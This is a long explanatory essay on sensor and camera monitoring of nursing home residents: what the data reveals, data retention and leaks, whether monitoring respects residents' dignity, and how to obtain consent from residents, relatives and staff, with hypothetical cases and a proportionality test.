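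Silhouettes of people walking reveal even more. *MHRGait* (2026) compares methods, one of which recognised 99.3% of people walking normally and 90.3% after they had changed clothes. *GaitFace* (2026) reports that such methods perform poorly at long distances, but a bedroom camera is only a few metres from the resident.

Nobody needs this software to identify a resident in a private room, because a file labelled "Room 12, 3:10 a.m." is enough for anyone who knows who lives there. If the vendor replaces the room number with a code, the home must still keep a list that links the code to the room so that carers know which door to open. The experiments matter more for roommates, visitors and staff, and for old recordings that a vendor describes as anonymous because it has removed the room numbers.

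### What a log reveals without images

A bed sensor, a bathroom door contact and a motion sensor produce nothing but times. Over a few weeks, those times could still suggest a good deal about a resident's health and private life:

| Pattern in the log | What a reader might infer | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom visits rise from one to five a night, and carers start changing the bed at 4 a.m. | Incontinence or a urinary infection | A new medicine |
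| Two people are on the bed every Saturday evening with the door closed | A sexual relationship | A daughter who sits there to watch television |
| The resident moves about in bed until 3 a.m. | Insomnia | A noisy neighbour |
| The walk from bed to bathroom takes 20 seconds instead of 14 | Physical decline | A new walking frame |

Researchers are looking for patterns in sensor data that reveal older people's health and routines. Strauven, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unobtrusive Nighttime Movement Monitoring to Support Nursing Home Continence Care*, attached accelerometers to a care mattress to detect the restlessness that may accompany urination at night, and tested them with six participants. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) used a year of data from motion, door, light and temperature sensors in the homes of older adults with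 chronic illnesses. *Periodicity Intensity Reveals Insights into Time Series Data* (2023) analysed sensor data from the homes of 24 healthy older adults for breaks in routine, which can point to changes in sleep, toilet use or eating.

Data on how often a resident uses the toilet would let a nurse spot an infection and help the resident get early treatment. But a relative with the family app could also see this data.

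Recording sexual activity is a particular problem because other people in the building may disapprove of it. About a quarter of nursing home residents remain sexually active, according to *Barriers Related to the Identification and Satisfaction of the Sexual Needs*. Professionals interviewed for *Dementia and sexuality in long-term care* said that homes rarely gave explicit support for intimacy, though everyone in the study considered it important. A log could therefore expose a relationship to people who could end it, and a wrong inference could harm a friendship in the same way.

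A sensor can also gain new uses without any change to the equipment. In *Deriving Multiple-Layer Information from a Motion-Sensing Mattress for Precision Care*, Bai, Ho and colleagues (2023) started with a mattress designed to detect residents leaving their beds. Its 30 areas register only whether something is pressing on them. The researchers then used the same on-off data for a wellbeing dashboard and for grouping people by their living patterns. A home can prevent this by deleting the individual readings once the alert has gone out.

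### When nobody can check what happened

Deleting images protects a resident's privacy but also removes evidence that could help her. Suppose the software reports a fall at 2:10 a.m. and a carer finds the resident in bed. She may have climbed back in, or the alarm may have been false. Without a picture, staff can't tell whether to examine her for injuries or report a fault.

Very coarse images don't solve this problem. *In-Bed Person Monitoring Using Thermal Infrared Sensors* (2021) acknowledges that staff could not monitor residents by watching the output of its 8-by-8 sensor. A clear recording can show how a fall happened. In their memory care pilot, Bayen and colleagues replayed recordings of falls to look for causes in both the resident and the surroundings.

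Limiting what is recorded can also limit the evidence of abuse. *Hidden camera catches alleged abuse at state-run veterans home* (Rosenblum and Danuff, 2026) describes a video that appears to show the assault of a Gulf War veteran in a New York home. A silhouette might show two people struggling, but it might not show whether the carer was hitting him or steadying him, or who the carer was. A system that saves only suspected falls would probably not have kept any recording of the incident.

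Recording everything does not guarantee evidence either. Yang and colleagues collected footage from two Canadian homes with cameras in common areas. In 2010, they obtained video of 65% of common-area falls in the home with 216 cameras and 28% in the home with 48. Because most falls happened elsewhere, the videos covered only about 29% of all falls in the first home and 10% in the second.

A rolling buffer is a reasonable compromise. The sensor continuously overwrites the last few minutes of images and saves a clip only when an alarm goes off or a carer presses a button. Mujirishvili and colleagues describe earlier systems that used such buffers to record everyday life selectively. Staff can review the clip after an alarm, but a fall that the detector misses leaves no clip unless a carer presses the button before the images are overwritten. A home that relies on clips therefore can't work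 out how many falls its detector misses.

### Later uses of the data

People may want to use stored data for purposes unrelated to the original installation. Residents of two Canadian homes, or those who decided for them, allowed cameras in common areas "for safety purposes", according to *Interactions during falls with environmental objects*. The homes later shared videos of falls and the matching incident reports with researchers. Ethics boards approved that study, and the results may help prevent injuries. A vendor may also improve its detector by training it on customers' clips, but it has a commercial interest in keeping as much footage as possible. The home should decide separately whether to allow training, instead of accepting it as part of the standard contract.

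Data about how much help a resident needs also has financial value. Many assisted living communities charge more for higher levels of care, so a record of five assisted toilet trips a night could support a higher fee. The same record could help a resident prove that she needs more care than she is getting. *Effects of a mobility monitoring system on the cost of care* examined an in-bed monitor in Swiss nursing homes and compared the cost of care with what the homes were paid for it. The researchers recorded care work with a separate assessment tool, so sensor data was not used to set prices, but it easily could be. Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in dementia care*, warn that families, clinicians, insurers and commercial platforms may share such data without transparent oversight. They give no example of an insurer that has used it.

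If a family sues a nursing home, a log of how long staff took to answer an alarm could help either side, depending on whether it shows two minutes or 40. Police investigating an assault may ask for the same records. If managers can choose what to delete after an incident, they will be tempted to keep only what helps them. A fixed deletion schedule, with a rule that suspends it as soon as somebody complains, reduces that temptation.

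Bedroom sensors also record the people who work there. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, investigated a residential centre's video surveillance as a way of controlling staff. It asked whether the system recorded voices and whether there were cameras in residents' rooms. APDCAT then penalised the foundation that ran the centre, because the cameras in certain rooms were excessive and less intrusive measures existed. Even a system without images shows how long each carer spends in a room. If managers use those times to discipline staff, carers have a reason to hurry a resident who needs to go slowly.

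### Leaks from hospitals and care homes

A breach at Verkada, a Californian security camera company, shows the damage possible when one vendor can access every customer's cameras. In March 2021 a hacker gained access to more than 150,000 live cameras, as well as audio recordings and Wi-Fi passwords, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator. The government's complaint alleged that Verkada had not required complex passwords, adequately encrypted customer data or secured its network. The Record reports that the hacker saw psychiatric patients resting in bed.

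Verkada said the hacker had accessed the cameras of only 97 of its 6,000 customers, according to SecurityWeek. The settlement required the company to set up a security programme that outside auditors would check. It also included a $2.95 million penalty for unwanted marketing emails, not for the breach.

Police in India said that hacked videos from a maternity hospital in Gujarat were being sold on the messaging service Telegram, according to the BBC's *Hackers steal maternity ward CCTV videos in India cybercrime racket*. The hospital's director told the BBC that the cameras were there to keep doctors safe. Newslaundry's *Hospital CCTV clips of women are being leaked and sold as porn* (2026) found hundreds of leaked clips, including some of women giving birth or lying unconscious in intensive care, and blames unsecured camera networks and a near-total absence of rules. A care home resident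 with dementia might never learn that footage of her had leaked, but people who know her could still recognise her.

Encryption and strong passwords would not stop someone in the room from taking pictures. Illinois prosecutors have charged two memory care workers over nude videos of residents, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit filed, second caregiver charged with sharing nude videos*. CBS News separately reported that one of the workers pleaded not guilty to charges involving videos allegedly taken with Snapchat. The case did not involve a monitoring system, but a carer could photograph a monitoring screen just as easily. This is another reason to show silhouettes on staff phones and to keep few clips.

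### A data plan for one bedroom sensor

Suppose a woman who often falls at night lives alone in Room 12. The home installs a depth camera on the ceiling, with software that runs inside the device. The home uses it only to call staff when she is on the floor, not to measure her sleep, set her fees or assess her carers.

| Data | Where it is | Who can see it | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
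| Depth images | The sensor's temporary memory | Nobody | After two minutes |
| Alert with the room number and one silhouette | Phones | Carers on duty | When the shift ends |
| Two-minute silhouette clip of each alert | The home's server, encrypted | The manager and a nurse, using both their passwords | After seven days, unless somebody disputes the alert |
| Times of the alert and the carer's arrival, and what the carer found | The home's server | Care staff and the manager | After 90 days, apart from real falls, which go into her care record |
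| Software version and faults | The vendor's computers | Support engineers | After 90 days |

The seven-day limit gives staff time to review a weekend's alerts on Monday and her family time to ask questions. If the sensor raised alerts as often as the updated Tokyo system, the server would usually hold two or three clips, with about five minutes of silhouettes in total. A camera that recorded continuously would store 168 hours of video in the same week.

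Her family has no access to the app by default. A nurse phones them after a fall, as before, and the resident can ask the home to send them a monthly summary. The vendor can connect to the sensor only when the manager opens the connection for a repair, and it receives no clips for training.

The manager should test the plan before relying on it. Disconnecting the internet will show whether alerts still reach the carers' phones over the home's own network. After eight days, the manager can check whether the first clip is still on the server or in the backups, where old files tend to survive. When the resident moves out or no longer needs the sensor, the home deletes everything outside her care record and asks the vendor to confirm in writing that it has done the same.

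This plan leaves two gaps. If the software misses a fall, there will be no clip of it. And if a carer handles the resident roughly in bed, nothing will trigger a recording, so a family that suspects abuse would need other evidence, such as injuries, witnesses or a separate camera installed for a limited time.

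## Judging whether continuous monitoring respects residents' dignity

The data plan for Room 12 limits who can learn about the resident's nights, but it doesn't settle whether the home should monitor her at all. Critics often say that monitoring offends residents' dignity. They use "dignity" to cover at least four complaints: loss of privacy, loss of autonomy, humiliation and loss of human contact. A home can address one of these without addressing the others, so it helps to ask what would have to be true for each complaint to be valid.

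### Four complaints

A resident loses privacy when other people gain access to parts of her life that she would rather control. Buhr (2025), in *Social aspects of privacy in technologically assisted dementia care*, uses the philosopher Beate Rössler's division of privacy into control over places, decisions and personal information. It is less clear whether a resident loses privacy when she is recorded but nobody looks. A camera that deletes its images unseen after two minutes takes nothing away if privacy means only that nobody has seen her. But if privacy means that she controls who could see her, she loses some of it as soon as somebody else holds the password.

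Monitoring reduces a resident's autonomy only if it changes what she can decide or do. Lahr and colleagues argue that sensors affect autonomy only through how staff respond. After an alert, a carer may walk with the resident to the window or steer her back to bed. But a home that installs a sensor against her wishes has already overruled her. People may also restrict their own behaviour to avoid alerts. *Distant Presence* (Iversen, Redmalm and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with older people who had sensors at home and were constantly on guard against setting them off, for example by napping or staying in the bathroom too long.

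Humiliation can mean the shame a resident feels, which requires her to notice the device or learn about the pictures. It can also mean treatment that ranks her below other people, which can happen without her knowledge. For example, a home that puts cameras only in the rooms of residents who can't complain treats them as lesser. A device can also humiliate a resident without recording anything private, as when visitors ask about the alarm mat beside her bed.

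The complaint that monitoring reduces human contact holds only if staff spend less time with residents or pay them less attention when they are there. Iversen and colleagues filmed a resident of a Swedish care home telling a carer about a garden outside her window. The carer's phone sounded an alarm and the resident faltered. When the carer looked down at the screen, the resident turned to the researcher and told her the story instead. This single incident shows that contact can suffer while the carer is still in the room, and a radar sensor that takes no pictures could have set off the same alarm.

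### The case for monitoring, premise by premise

The best argument in favour of monitoring has four premises:

1. Monitoring brings help sooner to people who are hurt.
2. It exposes abuse and neglect.
3. It can replace things that residents would mind more, such as locked doors, restraints and hourly checks that wake them.
4. A right to privacy exists to protect a person's interests, so an intrusion can be justified if it serves those interests well enough.

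If all four are true, a home that refuses to monitor a frail resident may be putting her privacy ahead of things that matter more to her.

The first premise has some support from the Californian memory care homes, where long waits on the floor disappeared after live alerts began. But the benefit to a resident depends on how often she falls. At the start of that study, about three falls in ten led to a wait of more than an hour. At that rate, a resident who falls four times a year could expect roughly one such wait a year, while one who falls once every four years could expect one in 13 years. Both would live with the sensor every night. The estimate is rough, but the first resident has a much better reason to accept monitoring than the second, and a policy of fitting every room doesn't take that difference into account.

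American campaigners for bedroom cameras have relied mainly on the second premise, arguing that abuse and neglect were serious and common enough to warrant filming. Opponents replied that cameras would demoralise an already overstretched workforce and would not guarantee good care, just as cameras in convenience stores had not stopped crime. Dementia Australia's *Video surveillance in residential aged care* (2022), a policy statement, concludes that there is too little evidence to tell whether video alone reduces serious incidents or improves care. It cites a study of psychiatric care in which residents and staff felt more secure with cameras but were not objectively safer.

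A more basic problem is that the first two premises support different devices, since a fall detector that hides faces and deletes its images provides little evidence of abuse. A vendor can't claim that one product is as discreet as radar and also provides the evidence a video camera would. A video camera also films the possible victim all day to catch a possible offender, so the victim bears most of the intrusion.

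### Does monitoring replace restraint?

The third premise is the most attractive because it compares monitoring with what residents actually put up with. Lahr and colleagues say that sensors support autonomy most clearly when they replace physical restraint. Swedish carers told Iversen and colleagues that monitoring let some residents use the toilet in peace. At night, a carer could look at a screen and wait two or three minutes for a resident to return to bed, instead of going in and making her anxious.

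The danger is that homes add monitoring to older restrictions instead of replacing them. *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* (2022) finds little evidence that tracking gives people with dementia more freedom of movement, and cites research in which homes used it alongside locked doors and bed restraints. *Factors Affecting the Implementation, Use, and Adoption of Real-Time Location System Technology*, a 2021 systematic review, reports that care providers regard surveillance as an intermediate measure to try before physical restraint. Trying surveillance first could spare a resident physical restraint, or it could be a step towards it.

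Few studies directly compare surveillance technology with physical restraint. *Quality of life of nursing-home residents with dementia subject to surveillance technology* (te Boekhorst, Depla and colleagues, 2012) followed 170 Dutch residents with surveillance technology and only 22 in physical restraints. Staff chose who got which, and the restrained residents may already have been frailer or more restless, so the comparison can't isolate the technology's effect. Homes can also try to reduce restraint in other ways. *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes* (2023) reviews ten studies of such attempts, most of which involved training staff. Some attempts reduced or eliminated restraint, and others did not.

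Night checks are just as hard to give up. In *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia*, van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and Wouters (2025) found that nursing staff tended to continue their usual rounds after the new equipment arrived. Their caution is understandable when a system is new and raises false alarms, but it means the resident is monitored by a sensor and still has staff opening the door at night.

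A home that relies on the third premise should therefore write down which measure it will stop, and when. It should also check how staff respond to alarms. Lahr and colleagues advise staff to help patients do what they got up to do. If a carer instead puts a man back to bed every time he sits up, the sensor and the carer together restrict him much as a bed rail would.

### Rights as protection for interests

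The fourth premise comes from the interest theory of rights, which the CareMedia team used to defend its filming of a dementia unit. On this theory, a person has a right when one of her interests is important enough to place other people under a duty. The theory can therefore explain what rights people keep when they can no longer make decisions, which is hard for a rival theory that ties rights to the power to choose. The CareMedia team pointed out that residents with dementia still have an interest in a private sphere and often need carers' help to keep it.

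Under this theory, rights can also conflict. Carers have to enter a resident's intimate space to wash her or treat a wound, so care homes already balance her privacy against her health. The CareMedia team proposed looking at the interests behind each right and seeking the arrangement that best serves them all. The team filmed only shared spaces and left one large activity area without cameras to accommodate people who objected.

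Whether an intrusion is justified depends partly on whose interests it serves. A carer who washes a resident intrudes on her for her own good. The CareMedia team told the residents' representatives that the research would bring their relatives no direct benefit, so the people who stood to gain were future residents. A theory on which a resident's own health can outweigh her privacy doesn't automatically imply that other people's health can too. That needs a further argument, such as that the burden is slight and most people would accept it to help others. This argument is plausible for 25 days of filming in corridors and dining rooms, but much less so for a permanent bedroom camera whose footage trains a vendor's software.

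The person weighing a resident's interests often has a stake in the result. In *Investigating Ethical Dimensions and Tensions with Respect to the Use of RTLS*, Grigorovich, Harvey and colleagues (2024) studied a location-tracking system in one Ontario care home, with 47 participants. Residents were generally unaware of the system's purpose and cared more about how it looked. Most of the care partners and managers knew little about residents' preferences. They believed that cognitive impairment or frailty disqualified residents' past and present wishes, including the wish for privacy, and that safety could override them. Anyone who believes this will put safety ahead of privacy every time. One home can't show how common the attitude is, and the published summary doesn't break down the 47 participants. Still, the finding is a good reason to require anyone who weighs a resident's interests to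 find out first what she wants.

### A camera she doesn't know about

Iversen and colleagues found that care workers treated residents' unawareness of monitoring as a benefit because it kept residents calm. This view has some merit, since a resident who doesn't notice a sensor won't feel ashamed of it, lie awake because of it or hurry out of the bathroom to avoid setting it off.

A resident who never notices the monitoring can still be wronged. Suppose a man secretly watches a woman undress through a hole in a wall and is never caught. She feels nothing, but few people would deny that he wronged her, because it was up to her whether he could watch. The care home has a far better motive, which can justify monitoring a resident, but the monitoring is still an intrusion. The home therefore needs a reason it could defend to the resident, even if she never asks for one.

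The example works less well for a resident who would not understand what a camera does, even if someone explained it. Suppose a woman who always locked the bathroom door now undresses cheerfully in the corridor. One view is that her lifelong modesty still counts, so carers should cover her and keep cameras away. Another is that all that matters is what she enjoys or minds now, and she doesn't mind being seen.

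Buhr offers a third answer, that privacy contributes to well-being even after a person has become less able to make independent decisions. He interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 relatives in Germany. An 81-year-old woman in a care facility felt best when she could decide for herself whether to be alone or in company. This is good evidence that privacy can still matter to a person with dementia. But everyone Buhr spoke to could take part in an interview, so his findings may not hold for people who no longer notice whether anybody is looking. For them, the case for privacy depends more on the values they used to hold, and on how carers and relatives might treat them after seeing the pictures.

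Staff deceive a resident if they hide a sensor because she would object, but not if they explain it whenever she asks and she later forgets. Lahr and colleagues recommend telling patients, carers and relatives about sensors, but not putting a sign on the outside of the door, because it could stigmatise the person inside. Homes can check their practice by asking whether a carer would be comfortable explaining the device aloud in front of the resident.

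### Four hard cases

A bedroom camera may film a resident undressing alone. Carers may also see her naked every morning, but they are there to help, she can see them, and they leave without a picture. In the studies that van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues reviewed, residents worried more about cameras than about other devices, particularly about being recognisable during personal care. Dementia Australia points out that people with advanced dementia often wash, use a commode and see the doctor in their bedrooms, so keeping cameras out of bathrooms doesn't solve this.

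Some hospitals let nurses or patients ask for a video feed to be turned off during personal care, according to *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, a 2026 scoping review. That works if a nurse is in the room, but a woman with dementia who undresses alone at 4 a.m. won't ask. A sensor that can't produce a recognisable picture is better for her. If a camera is necessary, its software should automatically hide her body before anyone can view the image, so that her privacy doesn't depend on a carer remembering to press a button.

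Suppose a married couple spend the night in a bed where the software has only ever recorded one person. An anomaly detector could flag this as unusual and send a carer into the room. The couple would lose privacy even if no picture left the room, and if they stopped sharing a bed to avoid another visit, they would lose some autonomy too. The fault lies in setting the software to report anything unusual, since an alert only for a person on the floor would not have disturbed them. The couple could also have a switch that turns the sensor off for two hours. A fall in that time would go undetected, but most couples accept that risk at home. If staff have real doubts about whether one partner is willing, they need to speak to both people and assess the situation properly, because an anomaly score can't show consent.

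Some residents ask to be watched. According to a study of Swedish care staff, *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* (Emilsson, Karlsson and Svensson, 2023), cameras can reassure people who are afraid of falling, although not everyone wants one. If a resident understands the camera and asks for it, refusing her to protect her dignity would be patronising. Staff should still ask what she is afraid of. She may want a camera because nobody answered her call bell last week, in which case the home should also improve how it responds to the bell. Her request doesn't count as consent from a roommate, and she should be able to change her mind.

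A man who is frightened by the device is harder to help, because an explanation may comfort him for only ten minutes. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a 2024 review of research on mental health wards, reports that some staff thought bedroom cameras disturbed patients' sleep less than physical checks, while others worried that the cameras increased distress and paranoia. Patients on those wards differ from nursing home residents, but a man with dementia could also mistake a blinking light for an eye. If the device frightens him night after night, it is certainly harming him, and the fall it might detect may never happen. The home should remove it and try something he doesn't mind. Hiding the camera would end his fear by deceiving him. A less noticeable sensor is acceptable only if the home has a strong reason to use one and would be willing to tell him about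 it.

### What residents and families say

Van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues reviewed 31 articles from 14 countries and identified 12 groups with a stake in surveillance technology. Several residents accepted that they had given up some privacy by moving into a nursing home, and felt safer if staff knew where they were and answered their alarms. Some thought technology could protect privacy, since coded doors kept other residents from wandering into their rooms. They feared that devices would replace the contact with staff that they valued highly, and they wanted their rooms to keep feeling like home.

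Much of this evidence is second-hand. Of the 20 articles that featured residents, three were based entirely on what residents said themselves. The other 17 relied at least partly on someone else, usually nursing staff, to give the residents' views. Such proxies can be wrong in predictable ways, and the review cites a study in which nursing staff tended to overestimate residents' well-being.

In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Löbe and Petersen (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family caregivers in Germany, using short comic strips to explain a GPS bracelet, a dressing aid and a camera that detects negative emotions. Most participants liked the bracelet overall, but many rejected constant tracking. Some people with dementia would have accepted less safety in return for privacy, while some relatives would have restricted privacy to guarantee safety.

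Participants were most critical of the emotion camera. They disliked the constant observation, and many also defended the right to be in a bad mood. One relative imagined somebody arriving to calm her down at the first sign of anger, and compared it to being put on drugs. "Aggression is just part of life, too," she said. This objection to detecting agitation applies even when the detector is accurate and the carer is kind. It is much weaker when a resident is about to hurt somebody, and participants who defended the right to show emotions made an exception for danger.

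Ten of the 12 people with dementia were at an early stage, and most were judging devices they had never used. Someone who has only seen a drawing of a camera may view it more or less favorably after living with a real one for a month. Buhr's interviews covered almost the same devices and the same numbers of people, so the two samples may overlap. Agreement between the two studies therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

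One of Buhr's participants, a 79-year-old man with early dementia, distinguished surveillance in prison from a family watching in order to help, a distinction the other studies don't bring out. Buhr concludes that sharing data within a close relationship need not violate privacy. This may be right for a loving daughter, but some residents have relatives they would never confide in. A nursing home also shares data with shift workers, managers and a vendor, and few residents would describe all of them as family.

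Relatives have interests of their own. *Perceptions of care home residents, families and staff about wearable devices*, a 2026 scoping review, found that relatives valued the reassurance wearables gave them and might accept some loss of the resident's privacy or dignity in return. That reassurance benefits the relative, but the resident has to wear the device. The review of attitudes to remote monitoring mentions an online survey in which patients and families found video less intrusive than an observer in the room. Because the survey compared video with a stranger sitting by the bed, we can learn little from it about people who would otherwise be left alone.

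### Missing voices

Hardly any of this research includes people with advanced dementia, who are the most likely to have a sensor and the least able to object. *An instrument to facilitate value-driven conversations on surveillance technology* (van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make these conversations easier with cards describing different values. Only four of the 34 interviewees were residents. The cards were too demanding for people with moderate to severe dementia, so the researchers asked the residents simpler questions instead.

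Homes' own documents can also overlook what residents know. *Prevention and preparedness for missing episodes* (2026) examined Swedish documents on preventing residents with dementia from going missing and found that none treated residents or relatives as a source of knowledge. Yet a resident may leave because she dislikes the place or the care, and staff could use a tracker to bring her back without learning why she left.

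When residents can't be interviewed, researchers could learn something by observing them. They might compare how often a resident covers a sensor, avoids part of a room or wakes in distress during weeks with and without the device. Researchers have also given little attention to roommates and visitors, who may appear in the recordings.

### Staff are watched too

In the studies that van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues reviewed, nursing staff feared that monitoring was a "big brother tool" that showed a lack of confidence in them. Maintenance workers also worried about observation. Some managers wanted data to hold staff to account and to defend the home when families alleged neglect, though they conceded that answering an alarm doesn't prove that anyone gave care. In the Swedish homes, a second phone app listed carers' tasks and compared the time they spent with each resident to a calculated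 ideal.

The CareMedia team argued that carers' duty to help improve care outweighs their interest in working unobserved. This argument is stronger for CareMedia than for most products because the team gave staff unusual protection. The home's managers could not see the recordings, nobody faced punishment for taking part or refusing, and staff who refused could work on another unit. The researchers would report only physical or sexual abuse. The argument applies to a home that buys a commercial system only if the home offers similar safeguards.

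In *Cameras on beds*, Berridge, Halpern and Levy (2019) discuss the risks that in-room cameras will make care workers feel less trusted and that homes will start using cameras to monitor staff. According to McKnight's, a trade publication, their survey covered 273 long-term care professionals in 39 US states and the District of Columbia, and 75% named at least one potential drawback of cameras. Someone can name a drawback and still favour cameras, so the figure doesn't measure opposition.

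Recordings can also clear a carer of a false accusation, so some staff have good reason to want them. A fair policy would let managers open recordings only to investigate a specific complaint and give the carer the same access to the evidence. If alarms go unanswered, managers should check whether enough people were on duty before they blame anyone.

### Exception or standard?

Dementia Australia does not endorse broad video surveillance in residential care. It wants any use to be "proportionate and targeted", and says nobody should be monitored by video merely because they have dementia. It would rather homes invested in staff training, person-centred care and buildings that are easier for people with dementia to use. It also cites a warning from Australian law reformers that video surveillance may itself be a restrictive practice, meaning one that limits a person's rights or freedom of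 movement.

Lahr and colleagues, a group of Swiss-based clinicians, engineers and philosophers, start from almost the opposite position, that unobtrusive sensors should become a clinical standard for people with dementia, especially those at increased risk of falling. They compare this with intensive care, where hospitals monitor patients closely and assume consent. But patients usually leave intensive care after days, while a nursing home resident may spend the rest of her life in the monitored room. They also conclude that sensors raise no problem of harm in clinical practice because they presume staff won't use the information harmfully, which looks optimistic given the hospital and care home leaks.

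The two positions overlap. Lahr and colleagues also consider long-term video surveillance ethically problematic, and Dementia Australia's statement is about video, not radar or bed sensors. Both could accept a bed sensor for a woman who keeps falling at night. They disagree about whether people should have to justify installing a device or justify leaving it out. In a resident's own bedroom, installing it should require the justification, because the intrusion is certain and continues every night, while the benefit depends on the resident, the device and the staff on duty. Lahr and colleagues themselves call the evidence of benefit sparse.

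### A proportionality test

A home can apply that burden by asking four questions separately for each resident and each device. Suppose Mr Ames, who has dementia, has fallen twice on the way to the toilet. Staff look in on him every hour at night, which often wakes him, and his daughter has asked for a camera.

| Question | An answer that fails | An answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| What specific purpose does the device serve? | "To keep him safe" | "To tell the night carer that he is getting up, so that she can walk with him" |
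| Does he really need it? | "He has dementia" | "He has fallen twice in six weeks on the same route" |
| Is it the least intrusive means? | "The camera came with the package" | "A night light and a late toilet visit did not help, and a bed sensor is enough" |
| When will the home review it? | "If there is a problem" | "In six weeks, and it comes out unless we decide to keep it" |

The sensor's approved purpose limits how it may be used, so each new use, such as giving a resident's daughter a record of his sleep, has to be assessed again for whether it respects his dignity.

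Whether monitoring is needed should depend on the resident's own needs. Lahr and colleagues would also count indirect benefits, such as time saved for the whole team. Almost any device could be justified on that basis, so a home that relies on saved time should be able to show that the resident gets some of it.

The least intrusive measure should be chosen from those that work for the resident. A bed sensor that misses half his attempts to get up is no use to him, even if it is less intrusive than a radar. The comparison should also include the hourly checks he already puts up with and measures that need no sensor, such as a clearer route to the toilet or a change of medicine.

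The review needs figures that staff collected before the device was installed. Suppose carers used to open a resident's door eight times a night and the home cuts this to two. He is disturbed six fewer times, but that benefit disappears if false alarms cause six or more needless visits a night. With three, carers still open his door less often than before, but with seven they open it nine times and he is worse off, even though the sensor is doing what the vendor promised.

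For a week before the trial and a week during it, staff should also count how often somebody spends time with Mr Ames without being prompted by an alarm or a task. They should note whether he seems frightened by the sensor or tries to remove it. If, at the end of the six weeks, he falls no less often, sleeps no better or has less company, the home should take the sensor out or change how staff use it.

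## Obtaining consent from residents, relatives and staff

The home may have good reasons to put a bed sensor under Mr Ames's mattress, but it still needs to ask him. His daughter's request for a camera shows what she wants, which may differ from what he wants now or would have wanted before he had dementia.

### Asking Mr Ames

Staff should start by showing the resident the sensor, at a time of day when he is alert and has his hearing aids in. A carer might tell him, "This strip goes under your mattress. When you get up at night, my phone rings and I come and walk with you. It doesn't take pictures. You can say no." She can then press the strip so that he hears the phone ring. Plain words alone may not be enough. The value cards proved too demanding for many residents, even though they were written at B1, a language level that van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues chose to suit most of the population.

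The carer then has to find out whether the resident can understand this choice, weigh it and communicate an answer, which is what having capacity for the decision means. She can ask him what will happen when he gets up, what he might dislike about it, and what staff will do if he refuses. He may be able to decide about the strip but not about a camera that sends clips to a vendor, because the camera involves people and risks he can't see. Staff should check his capacity as carefully when he agrees as when he refuses, because questioning it only after a refusal makes the assessment a way to overrule him.

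If the resident has capacity and refuses monitoring, staff must respect his decision. Even Lahr and colleagues, who want sensors to become standard in dementia care, say that staff must deactivate the equipment when a competent patient withholds consent. If the resident agrees, staff record what they told him, what he said and how he can change his mind.

If the resident lacks capacity, the home needs proxy consent, which is permission from someone legally entitled to decide for him. Whether his daughter has that power depends on local law. Lahr and colleagues want relatives to help establish what the patient would have wanted, so staff should ask her how he used to feel about being watched or helped at night. Asking whether a sensor would put her mind at rest wouldn't tell them what he would have wanted.

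Mr Ames cannot give legal consent, but he can still show assent or dissent, which means agreeing or refusing through words or behaviour. Refusing a room sensor is harder than refusing a wristband, which he could take off. Staff need to notice if he covers the device, unplugs it, avoids part of the room or keeps asking who is there. Some signs are ambiguous. If he pulls the sensor strip out from under the mattress, he may be objecting to it or making the bed. A carer could explain it again the next day and put it back once, but if he pulls it out again, she should treat that as a refusal. The night carer should be allowed to switch the strip off without waiting for a manager.

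The home should ask the resident for consent again at the six-week review, whenever his condition changes, and before it uses the sensor for anything new. His capacity to decide can return as well as decline. If his daughter agreed for him while an infection was making him confused, staff should ask him once he has recovered, and his answer should replace hers.

### When refusing costs too much

A resident may fully understand the sensor and still not be free to refuse it, most clearly when a home admits only people who accept monitoring. If he has to leave hospital and no other home nearby has a vacancy, his signature on the admission form does not show that he freely agreed to monitoring, because he needed somewhere to live.

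A discount can put pressure on residents to consent. Taking $150 a month off the fee for accepting a sensor amounts to charging $1,800 a year for refusing one. Residents whose savings are running out can't ignore that difference, even if wealthy residents can. It would be fairer to charge the same fee whether or not a resident accepts the sensor, or to sell it as an optional extra with no charge for refusing.

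Telling a resident that without a sensor a fall might go unnoticed until the next round isn't coercion, provided it is true. But the home can make refusal more dangerous if it cuts the night rounds for everybody once most residents have sensors, because those who refused then lose their checks and have nothing in their place. For consent to be freely given, the home has to keep the old rounds for residents who refuse.

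Staff are also under pressure to accept monitoring, and a carer who can't afford to resign has hardly made a free choice by staying. Some legal scholars still argue that employees who stay in their jobs after learning about surveillance have consented to it, and this argument may protect an employer in court.

### How CareMedia asked

The CareMedia team faced most of these problems when it filmed the shared areas of a dementia unit for 25 days. The home first mailed the residents' legal representatives a letter and a two-page description of the study in simple language. Within two weeks, the unit's social worker phoned them to ask whether the researchers could contact them. Evening information meetings drew few people, but families were receptive on the phone. The team trained staff who would have access to the unit, wrote to families four weeks before filming, and put up a sign at the entrance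 two weeks before. The sign also listed the spaces without cameras.

The researchers then tried to get each resident's agreement, and planned to accept any refusal, verbal or nonverbal. None of the residents could show that they understood, even at a basic level, that the team would be filming them for research, that taking part was voluntary, or what it might mean for them. The researchers asked carers whether the visit had fallen on a bad day. They concluded that the residents lacked the capacity for assent or dissent, and noted in support that someone else already made treatment decisions for all of them.

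That conclusion goes too far on dissent. A woman who can't explain what a research study is may still be able to show that she doesn't want a camera pointed at her, even if her son makes the decisions about her medicines.

All but one of the representatives agreed, but the team doubted how much this permission was worth. The representatives' legal authority covered clinical decisions but not necessarily research, and none of the residents had left written instructions about taking part in studies. The researchers could not tell how closely the representatives' decisions matched what the residents would have chosen. A son may know that his mother would want antibiotics for pneumonia but not whether she would agree to be filmed at lunch for a university study.

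At another site, the team had met someone who refused to take part and also objected to any recording on the unit. A camera in a dining room films everyone who eats there, including people who have refused, whereas an ordinary drug trial can go on without giving them the drug. An ethics board advised the team to leave one large activity room without cameras.

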